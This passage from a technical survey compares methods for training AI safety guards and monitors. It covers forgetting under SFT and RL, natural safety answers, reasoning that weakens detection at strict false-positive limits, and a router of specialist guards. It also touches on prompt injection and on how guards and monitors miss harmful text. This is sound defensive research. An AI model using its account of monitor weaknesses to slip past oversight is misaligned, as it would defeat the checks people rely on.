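Replay might also preserve a general ability to recognize harm in a guard built for one narrow application. Lakara and colleagues trained a guard for a bank's application against prompt injection, text that tries to override an application's instructions. Half of their 500 harmful examples were general attacks, and half were specific to the bank's application. The guard, built on Gemma 3 1B, reached an average F1 over the two classes of 0.92, compared with 0.45 for Gemma without training. But a monitor that labeled every query safe would also score 0.45 on their 467 safe and 114 unsafe queries, with the same 80% accuracy as untrained Gemma. The untrained model evidently couldn't tell safe queries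 from unsafe ones with the prompt they used, so there was no measurable ability for the general attacks to preserve.

### Training on the model's own answers

SFT on answers from another source can change a model a lot, even when the model already gives good answers. Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) studied this in *RL's Razor* with a small network that has to recognise whether a handwritten digit is even or odd. The network may answer with any digit of the same parity, so "8" is a correct answer to a picture of a 4.

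Suppose that for some picture of an even digit, the base model answers "4" half of the time, "8" 10% of the time and an odd digit 40% of the time. RL rewards both even answers equally. As the odd answers disappear, the even ones keep their proportions and end at 83% and 17%. SFT on examples labelled "8" ends at 100% for "8". Both models are now always right, but they have moved different distances from the base model. The usual measure of this distance is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, where *p*<sub>0</sub> is the base model and *p* the fine-tuned one:

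KL(*p* ‖ *p*<sub>0</sub>) = Σ<sub>y</sub> *p*(*y*) ln(*p*(*y*) / *p*<sub>0</sub>(*y*))

The RL model's KL divergence from its starting point is 0.83 ln(0.83/0.5) + 0.17 ln(0.17/0.1) ≈ 0.51. The SFT model's is ln(1/0.1) ≈ 2.30. Shenfeld and colleagues prove that, under simplifying conditions, RL with a right-or-wrong reward ends at the model that diverges least from the starting point among those that are always correct.

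In their experiments, models with a smaller divergence on the new task forgot less of the old ones. Their digit network had also learned to recognise clothes, and the divergence explained 96% of the variation in how much it forgot about them. Measures of how far the weights had moved explained only 34% to 58%. In Qwen2.5 3B, trained on maths, science or tool use, the divergence explained 71% of the variation in forgetting. These figures use KL(*p*<sub>0</sub> ‖ *p*), whereas the proof uses KL(*p* ‖ *p*<sub>0</sub>), so the proof and the measurements don't quite match.

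The answers used in training seem to matter more than the algorithm. The network forgot even less with SFT than with RL when the SFT used digit labels calculated to give the smallest divergence.

Chen and colleagues give figures for larger models. Their SFT runs used answers written by Llama 3.3 70B, and the drop is the average loss on other tasks, in points:

| Model and new task | SFT gain | SFT drop | RL gain | RL drop |
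|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, arithmetic | 25.5 | 36.4 | 60.4 | −0.5 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, general knowledge | 11.1 | 38.5 | 14.6 | −0.2 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, instruction following | 24.2 | 5.6 | 17.0 | 0.2 |

The divergence predicted forgetting less well in these experiments, with a correlation of 0.52. One version of Qwen2.5 1.5B had a divergence of 3.0 after training on general knowledge but lost 14.0 points elsewhere. Another had a divergence of 47.8 after training on instruction following and lost 6.2 points. Longer answers may raise the divergence by themselves, so comparing it across tasks is risky.

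Chen and colleagues also found that SFT caused severe forgetting when they sampled correct answers from the starting model only once, before training. This is unexpected because, according to the proof by Shenfeld and colleagues, such answers should give the smallest possible divergence. Chen and colleagues used at most five answers per question, so the model may have learned those exact wordings and lost the wider range of answers it would otherwise give. When they collected new answers at the start of each training pass, the models matched ordinary SFT on the new task with little or no forgetting. This takes less computation than RL, in which the model has to write new answers at every step. In a simulation, RL also caused forgetting when the new task was very far from what the model already did.

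The theory suggests that RL should mainly help monitors that write long answers. A monitor that replies "1" or "0" has only one correct answer to each item. Every perfectly accurate monitor gives that answer with certainty, so SFT and RL end at the same divergence. This fits the flat exam scores of Martin and Roger's one-digit monitors. It also fits the finding that QwenGuard, an image guard, lost general skill by imitating whole reports, while its RL counterpart didn't lose general skill.

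RL doesn't prevent every kind of loss. The guard that Li and colleagues trained with RL on one fixed set of policies became much worse than its base model at naming the right category.

### More natural target answers

If training on unlikely answers causes the loss, a developer could choose target answers to which the base model already assigns high probability. Zhang, Abdullah and colleagues (2026) tested a related idea on chat models in *When Safety Becomes An Outlier*. They suspected that the effects of safety training fade quickly because it teaches the same stock refusal for every harmful request. In Llama 3 8B, the initial gradient from a stock refusal was eight times as large as the gradient from a natural answer to the particular request, and about as large as the gradient from an arbitrary fixed sentence.

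To get natural answers, they weakened a chat model's tendency to refuse, then asked it to analyse how and why each request was harmful. They trained three base models on 9,000 harmless and 1,000 harmful requests, then on 10,000 harmless instructions from Alpaca. The table shows the percentage of harmful prompts that got a harmful answer before and after the Alpaca training. "Kept" is the share of the safe answers that remained.

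| | Stock refusals, before → after | Kept | Natural answers, before → after | Kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 49.3 → 74.8 | 50% | 28.8 → 58.7 | 58% |
| Mistral 7B | 23.9 → 86.5 | 18% | 10.5 → 70.1 | 33% |
| Llama 3 8B | 41.9 → 79.8 | 35% | 35.1 → 60.6 | 61% |

The models trained on natural answers were safer both before and after the Alpaca training and kept a larger share of their safe behaviour, but the evidence that they forgot more slowly is strong only for Llama. During the Alpaca training, Qwen's harmful answers rose by 30 points in the version trained on natural answers and by 26 in the version trained on stock refusals, so the first version's final advantage existed before the Alpaca training. Qwen also kept more of its safe answers (68%) when it was trained on its chat version's ordinary replies.

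Zhang and colleagues measure naturalness by perplexity, which is exp(−*m*), where *m* is the average log-probability that the original model gives each token. If it gives every token a probability of 50%, the perplexity is 2. Higher perplexity went with a larger rise in harm for each model (correlations of 0.49 to 0.67), but the correlation across all the models was only 0.28. Perplexity can help a developer screen target answers, but it can't replace a safety test.

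The findings apply only partly to guards. The study measures how well safety training survives later training, which matters to a company that retrains its guard, but it doesn't test whether natural answers protect general understanding. A guard should also give the same verdict on every harmful input, though that verdict can still be likely under the base model. If the prompt asks for "safe" or "unsafe" and the base model gives the right word a probability of 60%, the perplexity is 1/0.6 ≈ 1.7, lower than for any of the natural answers in the study.

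The lesson therefore applies mostly to guards that write explanations. A developer could replace the stock sentences in QwenGuard's training reports with a rationale that the base model writes for each case, which would require generating one answer per training example.

### Reasoning before the verdict

Reasoning in writing can help a model apply an unfamiliar policy, so training a guard to reason might seem a good way to protect that ability. The drawback, as Chegini and colleagues found with their fine-tuned Llama 3 8B, appears when false alarms have to be rare. Their comparison with the base model shows that fine-tuning lowered detection only when the model reasoned:

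| Harmful items caught at 1% false positives | Base model | Fine-tuned guard |
|---|---|---|
| Without reasoning | 31.8% | 40.0% |
| With reasoning | 29.5% | 13.8% |

A developer who looked at accuracy would make the opposite choice, because fine-tuning raised accuracy by 2.9 points with reasoning and lowered it by 3.1 points without it.

Chegini and colleagues measured how reasoning affects the score by cutting the reasoning off after every token and reading the probability of "unsafe" at that point. For one harmless message, an untuned Llama model's probability started at 9% and ended at 99%. The average over all the false alarms climbed in the same way. Once a model has written an argument for a verdict, the verdict follows almost automatically, even if the argument is wrong.

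A hypothetical case shows why this reduces detection when the false positive limit is strict. Suppose a monitor reads 1,000 harmful and 1,000 harmless texts, and reasoning pushes 700 of the harmful and 50 of the harmless ones to scores just below 1. Within this group of 750, the scores don't separate harmful texts from harmless ones. At the default cut-off, the monitor catches 70% of the harmful texts with a false positive rate of 5%. A limit of 1% allows only ten false alarms, so the operator has to raise the cut-off until it excludes four fifths of the group. The monitor then catches only about 140 harmful texts, or 14%.

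Averaging a model's scores with and without reasoning may combine the strengths of the two modes. Chegini and colleagues show this for detecting hallucinations, answers that the source documents don't support. On a set of questions about covid, the general model QwQ-32B caught 26.6% of hallucinations without reasoning, 70.6% with it and 79.2% with the average, again at 1% false positives. The operator has to run the model both ways, but the reasoning run uses most of the compute.

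Prompting helps less. Telling QwQ to answer "unsafe" only if it was at least 90% certain raised detection with reasoning on ToxicChat from 21.5% to 40.1%, but answering without reasoning remained better overall. Detection also depends on how the operator obtains the score. On safety tests without reasoning, QwQ caught 30.6% of harmful items when the score came from token probabilities and 10.0% when the model stated its confidence as a number.

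### Splitting the work between specialists

Mo and colleagues argue that a single guard does badly when it has to learn conflicting rules. For example, deleting emails without permission breaks a safety rule for agents but may not count as harm under ordinary content rules. To test guards on many kinds of harm at once, they built GuardZoo, a benchmark of 32,460 prompts, conversations and agent records from nine existing collections. They relabelled everything under one set of 15 categories. Three language models agreed on the labels of 20,133 items, and people decided the other 12,327.

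RouteGuard has five specialist models, each fine-tuned from Qwen3Guard-0.6B to cover one area: agents, cyber harm, physical harm, non-violent misconduct or social harms. Each specialist is trained to output "none" if a text is safe or belongs to another area. A router, also a fine-tuned Qwen3Guard with up to eight billion weights, processes the text first and selects the specialists that should check it.

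Splitting the work hardly helped on sources used in training, where RouteGuard had an F1 of 72.2 for naming the categories of harm and a single fine-tuned Qwen3Guard-8B had 71.8. The differences were larger on ToxicChat and OpenAI's moderation data, which Mo and colleagues left out of training. The last column is estimated from the published accuracy and F1. The number of harmful items caught is *E* × F1 / (2 × (1 − F1)), where *E* is the number of wrong verdicts.

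| | Accuracy | F1 for harm | F1 for categories | Harmful items caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single guard, Qwen3Guard-8B | 81.5 | 36.9 | 23.1 | 360 |
| Single guard, Llama Guard 3 8B | 84.8 | 66.1 | 46.4 | 990 |
| Specialists with a nearest-neighbour router | 79.5 | 29.5 | 19.3 | 290 |
| Specialists with an 8B router (RouteGuard) | 87.1 | 66.3 | 53.0 | 850 |

RouteGuard was the best at identifying the type of harm. It tied with Llama Guard on F1 for harm, but it missed about 140 more harmful items and raised about 300 fewer false alarms, a difference that matters to an operator.

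RouteGuard caught more than twice as many harmful items as the single Qwen3Guard-8B. Its specialist models can't account for this difference, because they process only the text that the router passes to them. The router started from the same model and was trained on the same conversations, but it sorted text into five broad areas instead of 15 narrow categories. That simpler task may have helped it with unfamiliar text. If so, a single guard with broader labels might get much of the same benefit.

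The router is also a new point of failure. If it flags nothing, RouteGuard labels the text "safe" without running any specialist. With a simple router that copies the labels of similar training examples, the same specialists caught only about 290 harmful items. An operator could instead run all five specialists on every text. They have three billion weights in total, so this would add less than 40% to the computation of the 8B router, but it would give each harmless text five chances of a false alarm.

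Mo and colleagues also report that RouteGuard is easier to extend. When they fine-tuned single guards on one area after another, the guards got worse at naming categories. RouteGuard, which got a new specialist for each area, kept more of its performance. But they updated its router on a 20% sample of the data from all the areas, while the single guards seem to have trained only on the new area each time. Part of RouteGuard's advantage may therefore come from replay of earlier data, which a single guard could use too.

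### Which method for which loss

These experiments used different models and tests, so the table compares the strength of the evidence and not the size of the benefit.

| What the guard loses | Method with the best evidence | Main result | Tested on monitors? |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge and skill | RL on the model's own answers, or SFT on a very short verdict | The image guard trained with RL matched its base model, while the SFT guard scored 21 points lower | Yes |
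| Answering a new question about familiar text | General instruction data after the classification training | Sticking largely disappeared in Martin and Roger's monitors | Yes |
| Following a changed policy | Matched pairs of policies with opposite verdicts | Song and colleagues raised the Policy Shift Score from 4.8 to 72.1 | Yes |
| Recognising harm in a new format | Training on the same cases rewritten in that format | Pham and colleagues raised F1 on agent records from 9.8 to 66.4 | Yes |
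| Naming the kind of harm in text from new sources | Specialists behind a router | Mo and colleagues report an F1 of 53.0, against 46.4 for the best single guard | Yes |
| Other languages | Fewer training examples | Edman and colleagues' smaller run did about as well as the untrained model | Yes |
| Accuracy on other subjects | One pass through the data | Gill and colleagues turned a loss of 8 points into a gain of 4 | No, on question matching |
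| Detection at a 1% false positive rate | A verdict without reasoning | Chegini and colleagues measured 40.0% detection, against 13.8% with reasoning | Yes |
| Old detection skills during later updates | Old examples mixed with the new ones | F1 on ordinary prompts and responses fell by only 0.35 points in Pham and colleagues' test | Yes |
| Instruction following in a finished model | Merging with the base model | Farn and colleagues brought IFEval scores back close to their original level | No, on chat models |
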